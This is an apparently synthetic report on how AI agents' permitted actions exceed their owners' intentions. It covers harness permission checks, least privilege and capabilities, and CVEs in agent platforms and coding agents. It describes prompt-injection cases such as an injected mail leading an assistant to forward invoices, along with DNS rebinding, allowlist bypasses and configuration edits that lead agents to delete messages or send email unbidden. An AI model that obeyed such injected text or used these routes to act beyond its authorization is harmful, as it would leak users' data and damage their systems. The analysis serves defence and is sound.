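# Action space exploitation in AI agents: misconfigured permissions, privilege escalation and dynamically constructed action sets

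## Actions, permissions and authority in AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the steps towards a goal and ordinary software, called the *harness*, carries them out. The model only produces text. To do anything else, it requests a *tool call*, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. For example, a call to "send mail" might include a recipient, a subject and a body. The harness builds the model's input, offers the tools and executes the calls. An agent's *action space* is the set of all tool calls, including their arguments, that it can make.

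Action space exploitation means getting an agent to execute calls that the system's owner meant to restrict. It often requires no broken software. An administrator leaves a setting too open, or writes a rule that matches more than intended, and the call passes every check. Much of the theory is older than language models. Operating-system researchers in the 1960s and 1970s studied who may do what to which file, and how those permissions can change while a system runs. Agents add a component that chooses its next action by reading text, some of which comes from strangers.

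### The agent loop

Suppose a small firm gives its staff an office assistant with tools for mail, calendar, files and a command line. An employee, Mira, asks it to move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday and tell the attendees. Her request starts a cycle that Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes as central to every AI agent. The details below come from Codex, the OpenAI coding agent Bolin works on, but the office assistant would run in much the same way.

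The harness first builds the input from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the environment and Mira's message. Each entry in the tool list has a name, a short description and a schema of the tool's arguments. In Codex, the list combines a shell tool that comes with the product, a web search that the model provider runs, and any tools the user has added. Each message also has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), which indicates how much weight the model should give its content.

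The model reads all this and returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a calendar search, with "budget" and Thursday's date as arguments.

The harness then checks the proposed call. Anthropic documents an unusually detailed check for Claude Code, its coding agent. The call goes first to hooks, which are scripts that the developer supplies, then to deny rules, then to ask rules (which make the harness stop for a person's confirmation), then to the session's permission mode, then to allow rules, and last to a function in the developer's application that decides any call still unresolved. A matching deny rule stops the call even if a hook has approved it. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order as deny, allow, ask, so the same rules could set different limits in the two products. If a call matches both an allow rule and an ask rule, Claude Code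 stops for a person's confirmation, but under Docker's stated order the call would run.

If the check allows the call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the input and queries the model again. The assistant finds the meeting, moves it in a second round, writes to the attendees in a third, and finishes with a message to Mira. Longer tasks take more rounds, and Bolin mentions hundreds of calls in a single turn. Each new input includes all of the previous one, so tool outputs remain in the model's input until the harness condenses the conversation to save space.

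The model never accesses the calendar directly. It sends a request to the harness, which holds the login and acts on the request. Every limit on an agent therefore changes either what the model is likely to request or what the harness will do with the request.

### Five sets

The word "allowed" can mean several different things. The table separates them, using the office assistant as an example. The five-set scheme is this report's own way of explaining the differences and does not appear in product manuals or standards.

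| Set | Definition | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The calls that the owner of the system meant to allow | Mail to colleagues, changes to the user's own calendar, reading the user's files, one reporting script on the command line |
| Permitted | The calls that the system's checks would in fact let through now | All of these, plus mail to any address in the world, because the administrator's rule for sending ignores the recipient |
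| Exposed | The tools whose descriptions the model sees at a given step | Mail and calendar; for a request about a meeting the harness leaves out files and the command line |
| Needed | The smallest set of calls that fulfils the user's request | Find the meeting, move it, send one message to the attendees |
| Reachable | All calls that could become permitted after some sequence of steps | The permitted calls, plus any command that Mira might approve for good when the harness asks her |

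A harness can store the exposed set as a list. The permitted set is implicit in rules and code, and an engineer can probe it by trying calls. The intended set is harder to determine because it exists mainly in the owner's head and perhaps in a policy document. The needed set depends on a request in ordinary language, which may have several reasonable readings.

Putting intention first has a precedent in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They counted a use of information as unauthorized when it went against the wishes of the person who controlled the information, whether or not it also broke the system's own constraints. On that definition, a message from the office assistant to an outside address is unauthorized even though every check approves it. They also explained why such gaps survive. Preventing all unauthorized use is a negative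 requirement, and proving that a system meets it means showing that its designers anticipated every threat.

The reachable set has a precedent in the same paper. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that someone named O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara already has access, whether he can change the specification of who has access, whether he can change who may change it, and so on upwards. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro explain that nobody can in general predict whether a program will gain a given permission, but an analyst can calculate a conservative bound that gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The loosest bound considers only the current permissions and the rules for changing them, and treats every program as hostile. Knowing how particular programs behave makes the bound tighter. Some rules for changing permissions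 make the question undecidable, though researchers have proved it decidable for at least three protection systems. For an agent, the hostile assumption seems sensible because the language model's behaviour is the part an analyst can least rely on.

An agent's set of permitted actions can grow without any attack. When Claude Code asks a user to approve a shell command, the user can choose to approve it and not be asked again. According to Anthropic, this choice writes a rule to a settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. An approval to modify files, however, lapses when the session ends. One approval may therefore cover a single call or many future calls, depending on the kind of tool and the option the user picks.

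### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

The exposed set and the permitted set are easy to confuse, but different mechanisms control them. In Claude Code, a deny rule that consists only of a tool name removes the tool from the model's context. A deny rule with a pattern, such as one covering only deletion commands, leaves the tool in context and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them. Qoder's agent toolkit has one setting for the tools that the model receives in a session and another for the tools whose calls the harness denies.

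Hiding a tool makes the model less likely to propose calling it, but doesn't block the call. The model can still produce the name of a tool missing from its list, by guessing or because the name appeared in text it read, and a harness that executes any well-formed request would then run it. Refusing a call prevents it from running, though the model may waste several rounds attempting it. Anthropic's bare-name rule does both, which is convenient but makes the distinction easy to overlook.

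A third measure is to tell the model what it must not do. Anthropic states that Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions in the prompt influence what the model tries but don't change what it is permitted to do. Codex likewise inserts a message telling the model about its sandbox, a restricted environment in which commands run, but the sandbox itself enforces the limits. According to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

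Teaching slides from UT Austin make a related distinction between the boundary on what an agent can access and the approvals it must stop and ask for. In the slides, the operating system enforces the boundary, so it holds even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

### Permission, authority and least privilege

Suppose the administrator fixes the mail rule so that the assistant can email only colleagues. The assistant can still create a calendar event, invite an outside guest and put text in the description, which the calendar service will deliver to the guest. It can therefore still get text to an outsider without having permission to send outside mail.

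Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permission from its authority. *Permission* determines what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. *Authority* covers all the effects it may cause, whether directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice is willing to send Bob copies. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file without having permission, and neither of them has broken a rule. The same gap often arises with agents that have a command line. Anthropic notes that a rule against edits in a certain folder stops Claude's file tools and the shell commands that the harness recognizes as writing there, but a script that the agent runs can still write to the folder if the script opens files itself. For that case, Anthropic advises enforcing the rule through the operating system.

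The distinction complicates *least privilege*, the best-known principle in the field. Saltzer and Schroeder hold that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", because this limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit when a question of misuse arises. In terms of the five sets, the permitted set should be no larger than the needed one. But Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether the principle means least permission or least authority, and they think the difference is enormous. The calendar example suggests why, since the repaired mail rule would satisfy an administrator who counts permissions but not one who counts effects.

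Two other principles from the 1975 paper apply to the check in the agent loop. *Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object. The paper advises scepticism towards proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and a lasting approval is such a result. *Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that an error in a list of grants tends to block legitimate access, which users soon report, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions tends to allow improper access, which goes unnoticed in normal use. They called all these principles warnings rather than absolute rules, and treated a violation as a symptom of potential trouble and a reason for careful review.

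### Lists, capabilities and ambient authority

Systems record who may do what in two main ways. An *access-control list* belongs to a resource and names those who may use it. A *capability* belongs to a user or program; Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource, each column is an access-control list and each row is a program's set of capabilities. Many textbooks go no further than this comparison and call the two equivalent.

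Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argue that access-control lists and capabilities are not equivalent, because a static table of permissions omits how programs refer to resources and how the entries change. Under access-control lists, a program names a resource and the system separately checks whether the program's account is on the list. In the kind of capability system they favour, the reference that names the resource also gives the program the right to use it.

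Miller and Shapiro illustrate the practical difference with two ways to copy a file on Unix. In the first, the ordinary copy command receives two file names as text. It opens the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. In the second, the user's shell opens the two files and passes them, already open, to a simple program that reads from one and writes to the other. This program needs no other access, although on today's systems it still runs with the user's full rights. Miller and Shapiro also give the everyday example of Solitaire, which needs only a window, the player's input and perhaps one file for saved games, but can read all the player's mail.

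Rights of this sort are *ambient authority*, which a program exercises just by naming a resource, without selecting or showing a specific grant. Miller and colleagues compare it to a world with doors but no keys, in which a door opens by itself for anyone permitted to enter. The office assistant uses ambient authority when it logs in to the mail server as Mira. Every message it sends goes out on her authority, whether the idea for the message came from Mira or from a document the assistant read, and the call contains nothing that would let the mail server distinguish the two cases. Under these conditions, someone who lacks a program's authority can trick the program into using it for them, making the program a *confused deputy*.

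For Mira's request, a capability-style assistant would receive one handle for a single calendar event and another for writing to its attendees. Access-control lists make such narrow grants awkward. Miller and colleagues observe that in practice these systems give the same rights to everything that runs under a user account; in 2003 they knew of no implementation that gave individual processes separate rights. An administrator using such a list can set Mira's permissions but can't set separate ones for a single run of her assistant.

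### How outside text and tools enter the loop

*Prompt injection* is the usual way for an outsider to influence which call the model proposes. The attacker places text in the agent's input that the model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of the user or developer. Say a stranger writes to Mira, and the mail contains a line addressed to her assistant, telling it to forward her latest invoices. Mira asks for a summary of her inbox. The mail tool returns the message, the harness appends it to the input, and the model now has Mira's request and the stranger's line in front of it as parts of one sequence of text. Roles and training push the model towards the right reading without guaranteeing it. If it follows the stranger, its next proposal is a call to send the invoices. The injection has changed the proposal and left the check alone, so what happens next depends on the permitted set,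 and with the administrator's original mail rule the invoices leave the firm. (A check that is itself a language model needs separate scrutiny here, since it may be open to persuasion by the same text.)

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a widely used standard that lets servers offer tools to agents. Bolin's example of a Codex tool list includes both the built-in shell and a weather forecast tool from an MCP server. MCP servers can also change which tools they offer during a session. A *skill* is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a kind of task, such as preparing the firm's expense reports. A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent in Claude Code has a separate context window and returns its result to the parent. It can also inherit the parent's permission mode, including the mode that skips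 approval prompts.

### Three ways to fail

Distinguishing these sets helps separate failures that news reports tend to conflate. In one, the permitted set exceeds the intended set. For example, the assistant can write to any address because a rule doesn't restrict recipients, or because nobody changed a default. The owner can find this gap by comparing the rules with what she meant, and close it by correcting the rules. Even without an attacker, a model that misreads a name can send a salary table to the wrong company.

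In another case, a permitted call serves the wrong person. Suppose a temporary employee with no access to the salary file leaves a note in a shared document, and the note leads Mira's assistant to read the file and mail it to him. Reading Mira's files and mailing colleagues are both in the intended set, so a rule that checks each call on its own would allow both. But Mira had asked for something else, and the needed set for her request contained neither call.

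The permitted set can also grow. The harness may refuse a call at nine o'clock and allow it at ten because someone granted a lasting approval in between, or because the agent wrote to the file that holds the harness's rules. An audit of the rules at nine would not have revealed the problem, since the dangerous call was reachable but not yet permitted. Security writers often call this *privilege escalation*, in the narrow sense of gaining authority that one did not have before. The term also has a broad sense, gaining or using more authority than the owner intended, which covers the open mail rule and the salary file too, though correcting the mail rule would not address the note in the shared document.

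## Restricted functions left open by misconfiguration

The administrator who let the office assistant email anyone wrote a rule that allowed it to send mail but didn't limit the recipients. She misconfigured the assistant if the mail permission has a field for allowed recipients, because she could have restricted the assistant to emailing colleagues. If the product only lets administrators turn sending on or off, no setting would have imposed the limit she wanted, and the fault lies with the supplier.

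A *misconfiguration* permits an agent to take actions its owner did not intend to allow, even though the system's settings could have blocked exactly those actions. The cause can be a value someone chose or a default nobody changed. A missing check that no setting can supply is a software flaw, and a rule that restricts recipients but matches more addresses than its author realized is a third kind of fault. An owner can correct a setting the same afternoon, but if a check is missing, she has to wait for a patch or switch the feature off.

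### A documented but unsafe default

Paperclip, an open-source platform for running teams of AI agents, is a hard case for this definition. According to Paperclip's *Deployment Modes*, the default mode requires no login and trusts whoever operates the local machine. The developers recommend it for personal installations and demonstrations, but warn against it when other people need to log in or when a network can reach the service. They offer a mode with a login for those cases.

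Suppose a developer works alone, has read that page, and is content for anyone at her keyboard to direct her agents. Her permitted set seems to match her intended set. A colleague with the same documentation accepts the same default, but then opens the service to the office network. He has misconfigured his installation, because everyone on the network can now do what he meant only himself to do, and the login mode would have prevented this. The warning in the documentation affects how much sympathy he deserves, but it doesn't block any calls.

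This arguably lets the supplier off too lightly, since a product can be dangerous as shipped, whatever its owners want. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software fault, has a category for insecure defaults, which suppliers can use to see what to change. An owner has the narrower question of whether her own installation permits more than she intended, and she can't answer it from the product's default alone.

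### Interfaces that accept strangers

People and programs use an agent platform's interface to create agents, assign work and read results. If the interface doesn't authenticate callers, anyone who can reach its address can use every function it exposes. An attacker doesn't need prompt injection, because the request doesn't have to pass through the model.

A missing login can also make another flaw much worse. GitLab's *GHSA-vr7g-88fq-vhq3* (2026) describes a Paperclip setting that holds a clean-up command, which the server runs without checking when someone archives a workspace. This software flaw lets anyone who can edit the setting run commands on the server, and the default local mode requires no authentication to edit it.

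Requiring a login does not guarantee that every function checks for one. Paperclip's login mode let unidentified requests continue under a "no actor" identity, so the code for each function had to check for a login itself. Layani (2026), in *Breaking the Paperclip*, reported several functions that lacked this check. One returned data about an agent's run to anyone who knew the run's identifier, even if the run belonged to another organization on the same server. Others disclosed the instructions written for agents, or the server's version and mode. These were software flaws by the definition above, since the operator had already chosen the login mode. They also show that without the fail-safe defaults Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, one forgotten check leaves a function open.

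Trust in local requests is harder to spot. Programs use a computer's loopback address to contact other programs on the same machine, and developers often treat a request to that address as proof that it came from the machine's user. But the user's web browser also runs on the machine, and code from a page she visits could send the same kind of request.

Browsers normally keep sites apart by name. In *DNS rebinding*, an attacker who controls a site's name makes it refer to the user's own computer. The browser then sends the page's requests there while still treating them as requests to the original site. Paperclip's local mode accepted requests under any host name and gave them administrator rights. According to Layani, a page could use those rights to install and start an agent that ran commands on the developer's machine. Paperclip fixed this by rejecting requests with unfamiliar host names.

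OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had a related problem even though its local gateway used a password. TechIntelPro's *Oasis Security Exposes OpenClaw AI Agent Hijack Flaw* attributes the problem to the gateway accepting connections from any website, exempting local connections from the limit on password guesses, and then registering the caller as a trusted device without asking the user. Digital IT News' *Oasis Security Uncovers Critical OpenClaw Vulnerability* reports that OpenClaw's developers released a fix within 24 hours.

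The careful developer using Paperclip meant to trust only people at her keyboard, but her installation also trusted web pages, so she had a gap after all. Strictly by the definition, she had misconfigured it, since she could have chosen the mode with a login. But Paperclip had recommended the local mode for her situation, and only Paperclip's own developers could make that mode safe.

### Paperclip: from sign-up to control of the server

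The most serious Paperclip vulnerability, CVE-2026-41679, affected the mode that does require a login. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-41679 (GCVE-0-2026-41679)* (2026) gives its severity as 10.0, the top of the scale. Someone without an account could run commands on any network-reachable default installation in that mode.

First, the outsider created an account. Paperclip left registration open by default and didn't verify email addresses. He could then request a lasting credential for a command-line program and approve the request himself. The credential gave him what Paperclip calls board-level access, which wasn't supposed to include administering the whole server.

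Next he used the credential to import a "company", Paperclip's term for a group of agents with their tasks and settings. Creating a company directly required administrator rights, but importing one required only board-level access. An imported company could include an agent configured to run a command on the server. Importing the company also made him a member of it, so he could start the agent, and the command ran with the server's own rights. Depending on the installation, this could expose source code, stored credentials and other systems on the internal network.

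Running commands was an intended feature of Paperclip. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, a security company, told SC Media that the authorization checks were the only thing stopping an outsider from running code on the server. Layani argues that platforms should treat an agent's configuration as a program. Paperclip's import function treated the configuration as data, even though one of the configuration's fields determined what the server would execute.

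Only the first step was strictly a misconfiguration. According to GCVE's *GHSA-68QG-G8MG-6PR7* (2026), Paperclip had a setting to close registration but left it off by default and omitted it from the deployment guide. An operator who found the setting could have kept strangers out. The developers had disabled email verification in the code, so no setting could turn it on, and the import function lacked an authorization check. With registration closed, an existing user without administrator rights could presumably still have used the import path. The official record lists an insecure default, improper authentication and missing authorization.

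The advisory and Layani's later report disagree about the root cause. The advisory blames open registration combined with self-approval, and treats the import flaw only as the route to running commands. It warns that even after the import function is fixed, a stranger with a lasting credential could still read internal settings or cancel other companies' agent runs. Layani instead blames the different requirements for creating and importing a company, since both operations have the same effect.

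Paperclip fixed the mismatch in version 2026.416.0 by requiring administrator rights to import a new company, and access to the existing company to import into it. The developers also tightened checks on approvals and agent activity, and later restricted which kinds of agent an import could contain. They kept open registration so that new users could join easily. Operators who don't want strangers on their server still need to change the registration setting themselves.

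There is some evidence that attackers used the flaw. In April 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded only a proof of concept. An entry dated 17 August from the EU's network of incident-response teams, reproduced by CIRCL, lists successful exploitation with 75% confidence. It doesn't include the attacker's identity or the number of victims, so the extent of the damage is unknown.

### Too much authority behind an ordinary tool

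Paperclip's attacker started outside the system, but an agent can also have too much authority when every caller is a legitimate user and every login works correctly. OWASP, a community organization that publishes guidance on software security, describes several versions of this problem in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in its widely used list of security risks for applications built on language models.

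Suppose Mira's assistant connects to the firm's file server through one service account for all employees. To serve everyone, the account needs access to everyone's files. The file server checks only the account's permissions, so the assistant can open a salary file whether Mira or the finance director asks. Mira can therefore use a function that the firm restricted to a few people, and she might do so by accident with an ordinary search. OWASP recommends that tools act under the individual user's identity, with the minimum rights necessary.

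An identity can also have too many rights even when it belongs to the right person. Services commonly issue an agent a *token*, a credential whose *scope* lists the operations it covers. In one of OWASP's examples, an extension meant to read data connects to a database under an identity that can also add, change and delete records. If the extension forwards database queries that the model writes, the model can delete records as well as search them. The owner may think the tool is read-only because of its name or description, but these don't limit what the database allows.

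Access granted in one product can also carry over to another. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Paperclipai package* relays a user's report that he connected Gmail to ChatGPT and later found that a coding agent under Paperclip could use the connection. He had not connected Gmail in Paperclip or separately in the coding agent, so a list of the connections he had made in Paperclip would not have included it. The agent sent a real email from his account, and retraction messages also went out after he stepped in to stop the workflow.

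A developer who installs an extension for one function often gets several. OWASP gives the example of an extension chosen to read documents that can also modify and delete them. Unless someone disables the extra functions, the harness makes them available to the model. An extension may also remain available because a team tried it during development, replaced it with something better, and never removed it. General-purpose tools create the largest action spaces. An assistant that only needs to write one kind of file can do far more if it has a command line, so OWASP suggests building a tool that only writes that file.

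### Excessive agency

OWASP groups these cases under *excessive agency*, a weakness that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. OWASP mentions prompt injection as a common trigger, but also a harmless prompt that is poorly written or a model that performs badly. The 2025 edition traces the weakness to one or more of three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

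For example, a developer might want a mailbox assistant to summarize incoming mail and pick an extension that can also send messages. An attacker could then send an email with instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The sending function is excessive functionality because summaries don't require it. An access token that covers sending as well as reading is an excessive permission. The assistant has excessive autonomy because it can send the message without anyone's approval. Removing the sending function, limiting the token to reading or requiring approval could each stop this attack, although approval works only if the user notices what she is approving. A cap on how many messages the assistant can send would only limit the damage.

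Excessive agency and misconfiguration overlap but are not the same. OWASP judges excessive agency by comparing an agent's functions and permissions with what the application needs for its intended operation. An owner who grants a broad token knowing what it covers has created excessive agency but no misconfiguration. Autonomy complicates the comparison because an owner may intend the assistant to delete files, but only after the user confirms. A harness that deletes them immediately has omitted a condition on a permitted call, which is a misconfiguration if the product offered a confirmation setting.

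The 2026 edition raised excessive agency from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. In the announcement (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgment and incident data agree most clearly. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* explains that a community vote determined 75% of the ranking and data from 7,714 incidents determined the other 25%. Third place therefore reflects how seriously practitioners take the risk more than how often it causes harm.

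### How much looser settings matter

In *AGENT-FENCE*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of settings directly. They ran eight agent designs with the same language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 91 research tasks built from questions with known answers. Over several turns, they introduced fourteen kinds of attack through channels such as web pages, tool outputs and messages between agents. They counted a security break when the record of a run showed, for example, an unauthorized tool call, an action under the wrong identity, or a corrupted goal.

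The experiment started with a standard configuration and then loosened one setting at a time, for instance by giving the agent more tools, more retries or a weaker sandbox. The table shows how the break rate changed.

| Attack | Standard settings | Permissive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Code-execution abuse | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Delegation attacks, which exploit the handing of work between agents | 0.18 | 0.46 |
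| Denial of wallet, which makes the agent run up costs | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Retrieval poisoning, which plants hostile text in material the agent looks up | 0.47 | Less than 0.10 higher |
| Planning manipulation, which alters the agent's plan | 0.44 | Less than 0.10 higher |

Looser settings more than doubled the attack success rate for code execution and delegation. This makes sense, since a wider tool scope or a weaker sandbox leaves more for a successful attacker to exploit. Looser settings barely changed the rates for retrieval poisoning and planning manipulation, but both already succeeded in almost half the runs under the standard settings, so an administrator who restored every permission to its standard value would still face them.

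Puppala and colleagues conclude that adjusting settings can fix some risks, while others come from how agents carry beliefs and plans from one step to the next. That conclusion depends partly on which settings they adjusted. When they turned off lasting memory in a separate test on two agents, successful attacks using retrieval poisoning and planning manipulation fell by up to 35%. In many products, memory is also a setting. The contrast therefore seems to be between limits on tools and budgets, which did little against these attacks, and limits on what the agent remembers, which did more.

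The figures warrant some caution because the paper gives one permissive rate for each attack without showing which loosened setting produced it, and its standard rate for denial of wallet is 0.58 in this comparison but 0.62 elsewhere. The researchers repeated some tests with a second model and found the same relative pattern but different absolute rates. They loosened one setting at a time, so the results don't show what happens when an owner loosens several together, as someone trying to get a new agent working might well do.

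### Ordinary instructions and harmful actions

In *AGENT-FENCE*, the settings governed tools, budgets and sandboxes. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) instead uses "configuration" to mean the files that describe an agent's role, values, memories and recurring tasks. Editing these files changes which permitted calls the model is likely to propose, but not which calls the harness permits.

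They took the 473 most downloaded skills from ClawHub, a public repository of skills for OpenClaw, and had a language model write two to five harmful actions for each. After they dropped the least serious, 1,590 remained. For each action, an automated search edited the files of a freshly installed agent, ran the agent with simulated tools, and kept promising versions for further edits. The edits could not include direct requests for the harmful action or manipulative tricks such as prompt injection. A separate judging agent, running on the same model as the agent under test, assessed the result. A success also required a low safety rating, so that actions the user had clearly authorized didn't count.

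The search achieved 39.2% of the target actions and found at least one harmful result for 75.1% of the skills. Another judging agent, which inspected only the configurations, rated 91.8% of the successful ones benign. In one case with a Slack skill, the search added a principle of "digital hygiene" to the agent's values and scheduled a regular clean-up, and the agent deleted messages in bulk. About 69% of successes involved changes to the file of recurring tasks, and the agent seldom asked the user for confirmation when carrying out those tasks.

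The agent that rated configurations "benign" checked for direct requests and adversarial tactics, so an instruction to treat confirmation as needless friction could pass. An automated system that knew the target had also chosen the wording. With 25 rounds of five edits, it could test up to 125 configurations, and only one had to work. The 39.2% therefore measures how often an automated search finds an innocent-looking configuration that leads to harm. The proportion of ordinary users who would write such a configuration could be far lower. Some successes may also have depended little on the edits, since the agent in the Slack tests impersonated a user in public channels without any change to its configuration.

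The same problem affects a comparison with prompt injection. On a subset of 100 skills, injections achieved 7.8% of the actions and the configuration search achieved 38.2%. Nöther and colleagues infer that a misconfigured agent is substantially more dangerous than one under attack from outside. But the search could keep revising the configuration based on its failures, so the percentages depend on the effort put into each method as well as on the danger. It is more certain that an agent can do serious harm with permissions that nobody changed and instructions that contain no explicit request for harm. Owners therefore have a reason to remove unused permissions even if they trust everyone who can edit the agent's files.

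### From simulations to agents in use

Both experiments leave out parts of a real deployment. In *CONTRA*, software imitates each tool from its description. A simulated messaging service may accept a deletion that the real service would refuse because the agent's token doesn't cover other people's messages. A firm's own harness might stop and ask for approval. In these cases, the model's proposal would be just as bad, but the restrictions on its actions would limit the damage. Real deployments could be worse in other respects, since agents often have many skills at once and *CONTRA* tested each skill separately. Neither study provides a basis for estimating how many working agents have dangerous settings.

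Measuring how often misconfiguration leaves restricted functions open would require evidence from agents in use. A scan of internet addresses could count the agent interfaces that answer without a login, but it would miss agents on private networks. It also couldn't show the scope of an exposed agent's tokens or whether the owner meant to leave the interface open. An open interface might be a public demonstration with harmless tools.

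Researchers can ask system owners directly through surveys, though respondents may not know the answer. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The article doesn't name the sponsor, but its commentary comes from an executive at Illumio, a security vendor. About a quarter of respondents said an AI system had reached data it shouldn't have seen, and a similar share said one had started an action nobody approved. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, only 49% said they could audit every action an agent took. The answers don't show whether an incident resulted from a misconfiguration, a software flaw or a permitted action that went wrong.

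The survey also asked respondents for their two main controls on AI. About a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common answer. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio attributes this to the difficulty of specifying in advance what a new agent needs. He says teams grant broad access to get the agent working and plan to tighten it once they understand the agent better, but rarely do. This could plausibly explain why permissions from a trial remain in daily use, but Illumio is a vendor with an interest in the problem, and none of the reported survey questions tested the explanation.

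## Permission rules that allow more than their authors meant

Suppose the administrator of Mira's office assistant corrects her mail rule to allow mail only to addresses ending in hale.example, as the firm's addresses do. The harness checks every message against the rule, so the assistant can no longer send mail to most strangers. But the rule also allows addresses at whale.example, because they have the same ending.

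She has written a *weak rule*, one that is enforced as written but checks something other than what its author cared about. She cared whether the recipient works at the firm, but the rule compares the last twelve characters of an address.

Even a correctly written rule fails if the harness ignores it. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has a mode that approves every tool call automatically. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this mode ignored the user's list of allowed tools. Since version 0.39.1, the program has checked the list in this mode too. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) lists a severity of 10.0, the maximum, but the advisory also covers a flaw in how the program decides which workspaces to trust.

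A wrong setting is usually easy to see. Anyone who finds Paperclip's registration setting can see that registration is open. A reviewer can miss a weak rule because it appears to match what its author wanted. The administrator's first mail rule, which ignored the recipient, may be both a wrong setting and a weak rule.

One Claude Code flaw could be classed as either a weak rule or a wrong setting. Claude Code has a list of commands considered safe, which it runs without confirmation. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-55284*, this list was too broad before version 1.0.4. An attacker who got text into the model's input could make the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without anyone confirming it. It seems better to call the list a weak rule, although the title of OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) calls it a permissive default allowlist, which sounds like a wrong setting.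 Anthropic wrote the list to pick out harmless commands, and it also picked out harmful ones. The owner of an affected installation hadn't written anything, and the remedy was a product update.

### Five levels of limitation

The administrator could also have set her limit at a different level. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five levels at which least privilege can apply to an agent. The table applies them to Mira's request to move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday and tell the attendees. Each row keeps the limits of the rows above it.

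| Level | A limit for Mira's request | What still slips through |
|---|---|---|
| Tools: which ones the model can see | Show mail and calendar; hide files and the command line | Any message to anyone, at any time |
| Invocation: whether this step needs the call | Allow sending only once the meeting has moved | A message to a stranger, sent at the right moment |
| Arguments: the recipient, object, amount or content | Allow only the attendees as recipients | Private notes from the calendar entry, which the model has read and can copy into the message |
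| Data: how much a tool returns to the model | Return only the meeting's title, time and attendees | Mail from a sub-agent that writes the notices and starts with all of Mira's mail rights |
| Delegation: what a sub-agent receives | Let the sub-agent send one notice to these attendees | Harm from a series of calls that each satisfy every limit |

Many products set permissions only at the broad levels near the top of the table. Surapani and colleagues describe systems that reduce the number of visible tools but leave each remaining tool with broad powers. OAuth, a common standard for letting one application act on a user's behalf in another, has the same problem when a service grants a general right to send email without limiting it to a particular recipient or task.

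The levels come from a review of 89 sources, so they organize the problem but don't measure how much each limit helps. Some are also easier to write down than others. An administrator can list tools once for the whole firm, but the correct recipients change with every request.

### A mail rule that checks its arguments

Now suppose Mira asks the assistant to send the agenda for Friday's meeting to everyone attending. The administrator's first rule allowed every call to the mail tool. A stricter rule could allow a message only if every recipient, including anyone copied, is on the meeting's attendee list and nothing is attached except the agenda file Mira selected.

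| Proposed call | Rule that names only the tool | Rule that binds recipient and attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agenda to the attendees | Allow | Allow |
| Send the agenda to an address outside the firm that is not on the attendee list | Allow | Refuse |
| Send the salary file to one attendee | Allow | Refuse |
| Send the agenda to the attendees, with salary figures in the text of the message | Allow | Allow |

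The stricter rule stops two of the three bad calls. It misses the last one because it doesn't check the text of the message. A fixed template for the text would stop that call too, but then the assistant couldn't add a useful explanation. The stricter rule also blocks some good calls. For example, if Mira wants to include a colleague who isn't attending, someone has to approve an exception.

The values that the rule compares must come from sources the attacker can't alter. Here the attendee list comes from the calendar service, and Mira chooses the file. If the harness instead relied on the model to say who was attending, hostile text in the model's input could change both the call and the attendee list used to check it.

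Even a rule that names the right argument can miss calls. In Claude Code, a deny rule can match a tool's parameter, or named argument. Anthropic explains that such a rule never matches a call that leaves the parameter out, so forbidding a value doesn't forbid a default that has the same effect. The rule also checks only the exact text of the value in the call. If the language model chosen for a sub-agent has both a short name and a full identifier, a rule against the short name won't match the identifier. Mira's administrator would have a similar problem with a mailing list, because one permitted address could deliver to hundreds of people.

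### Commands compared as text

Rules for the command line are especially hard to write because a single argument can contain a whole program. A typical rule compares the command's text with a pattern, but the *shell*, the program that interprets commands, can split the text, fill in values and run one command inside another. The pattern works only if its author anticipated all this.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets users list commands that the agent may run without approval. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), versions before 1.3 failed to stop unlisted commands nested inside a permitted one, so an attacker could use prompt injection to run them.

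A later flaw involved commands that the shell runs itself instead of starting a separate program. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) explains that Cursor let some of these run even though they were not on its list. They could change environment variables, which are named values that programs read. An attacker could therefore change how a trusted command behaved while its text still matched the list. Cursor fixed this in version 2.3.

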